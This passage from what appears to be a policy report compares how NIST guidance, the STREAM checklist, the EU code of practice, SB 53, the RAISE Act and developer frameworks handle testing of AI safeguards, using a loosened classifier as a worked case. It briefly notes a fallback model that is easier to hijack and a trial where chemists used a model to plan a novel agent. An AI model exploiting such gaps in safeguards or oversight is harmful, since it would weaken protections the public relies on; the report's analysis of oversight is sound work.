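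American guidance has focused on benchmarks. CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sought comments until 31 March 2026 on draft voluntary guidance, NIST AI 800-2. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* gives its aims as valid, transparent and reproducible evaluations. Reproducing a result requires knowing the configuration, such as whether fallback answers counted towards Fable 5.1's score on SRE Bench.

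Good practice on benchmarks does not establish that safeguards hold. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI testing bodies, published guidance on evaluations in July that explicitly excludes safeguard testing, red-teaming, and even automated tests of refusals. A developer could follow that guidance fully and still have no evidence about the classifiers it launched.

McCaslin and colleagues proposed a more specific checklist for chemical and biological tests in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), because published reports often contained too little for outsiders to judge the quality of an evaluation. STREAM has 28 criteria in six categories, including that a report state which version of the model the testers used and which safeguards were active. A report that met these criteria would make clear which snapshot produced a virology score, which the card for Mythos 5.1 does not.

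STREAM is voluntary, and its first version covers only benchmarks, so it would not cover the trial in which chemists planned a novel agent with Mythos 5's help. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied the checklist to three model reports from the spring of 2025, which were published before the checklist. According to the paper, several developers already share many details privately with government institutes. These developers could often meet more of the criteria by publishing what they already know.

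### The companies' own frameworks

SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their published frameworks, so a voluntary promise about testing can become enforceable. Signatories to the EU code of practice must state in their frameworks when they will run extra, lighter tests during a model's life. Neither specifies which configuration the tests must use.

Under its Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, OpenAI assesses a model's capabilities and safeguards separately. To assess capabilities, it aims to test a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds, run at its strongest settings. To assess safeguards, it judges whether the planned protections reduce the risk enough. The framework lets OpenAI decide how much evidence it needs about the final safeguards. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI's advisers found the safeguards sufficient although UK AISI had been unable to verify the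 final configuration.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took a similar approach to capabilities in its October 2024 version. It assumed that attackers might jailbreak a model or steal its weights, so it called for testing models without safety training that could hide dangerous skills. Anthropic has since revised the policy, but its use of a helpful-only snapshot for Mythos 5 follows the same reasoning. This reasoning determines which safeguards to remove, but not how close the tested snapshot must be to the released one.

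Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines critical capability levels and uses early-warning tests to detect when a model is approaching one. If a model reaches a level that calls for safeguards against misuse, the company reviews a safety case before general release. The safety case has to be about the safeguards the company intends to launch, but some of its evidence may come from earlier safeguards.

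### A classifier retuned a week after launch

Suppose a classifier catches 97 of 100 harmful requests at launch. A week later, after complaints about over-refusal, the developer loosens it, and it catches 94. Twice as many harmful requests now get through, although the catch rate has fallen by only three percentage points.

| Instrument | Does it bind? | Is a retest due? | Is an updated report due? |
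|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Voluntary, but a way to comply with a binding law | A full reassessment, if the change materially undermines the case for accepting the risk | Yes, on the same condition |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Only if the developer's framework promises one | Only if the change makes the model "substantially modified" |
| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | As in California | As in California, unless the state adds rules |
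| UK AISI's principles | No | Depends on the developer's plan for checks after launch | Depends on the same plan |
| NIST's draft | No | No, since it concerns benchmarks | No |
| STREAM | No | No | No, though it would apply to any new benchmark results in a report |
| OpenAI's framework (2025) | Through SB 53 | If the change is significant enough that the old assessment no longer applies | On the same condition |

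The EU's condition could be strict. Loosening a classifier is a deliberate change, so the developer would have to finish the reassessment and update its report before releasing the looser version. But the developer first judges whether the change is material, and it can hardly do that without rerunning at least a small test. Counting blocked requests would not be enough. When Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology classifier, for example, the effect on risk depended on how many of the newly allowed requests were dangerous.

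Developers could make this judgement much easier by stating specific thresholds in advance. The Code already requires them to report the foreseeable conditions under which their case for accepting the risk would fail. If the launch report listed a catch rate below 95% among those conditions, the drop to 94% would clearly call for an update. The developer and the AI Office could reasonably disagree about whether an update was needed if the report mentioned only a "significant weakening of safeguards".

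The Code's rule on routine updates may also contain a loophole. Developers must update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months unless the model's "capabilities, propensities, and/or affordances" are unchanged. Because safeguards are not on that list, a developer that had changed only its classifiers could argue that no routine update was due, even after several small changes that added up to a large one. The AI Office could reply that the Code elsewhere treats a version with different safeguards as a different version of the model.

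California's law doesn't make clear whether retuning a classifier counts as modifying the model. It defines an AI model as "an engineered or machine-based system", which might include the model's filters. But it identifies a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, which suggests that only the weights count. Each large developer must explain in its framework how it decides when a modification is substantial, so the answer may differ between companies that make the same change. For instance, Anthropic's 2024 policy tied full reassessments mainly to gains in capability, which loosening a classifier doesn't produce.

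Tightening the classifier probably wouldn't trigger any requirement under these laws and standards, because the developer would expect the risk to fall. The developer would usually be right, but stricter filters can also send more work to a fallback model that is easier to hijack, as happened with Fable 5.
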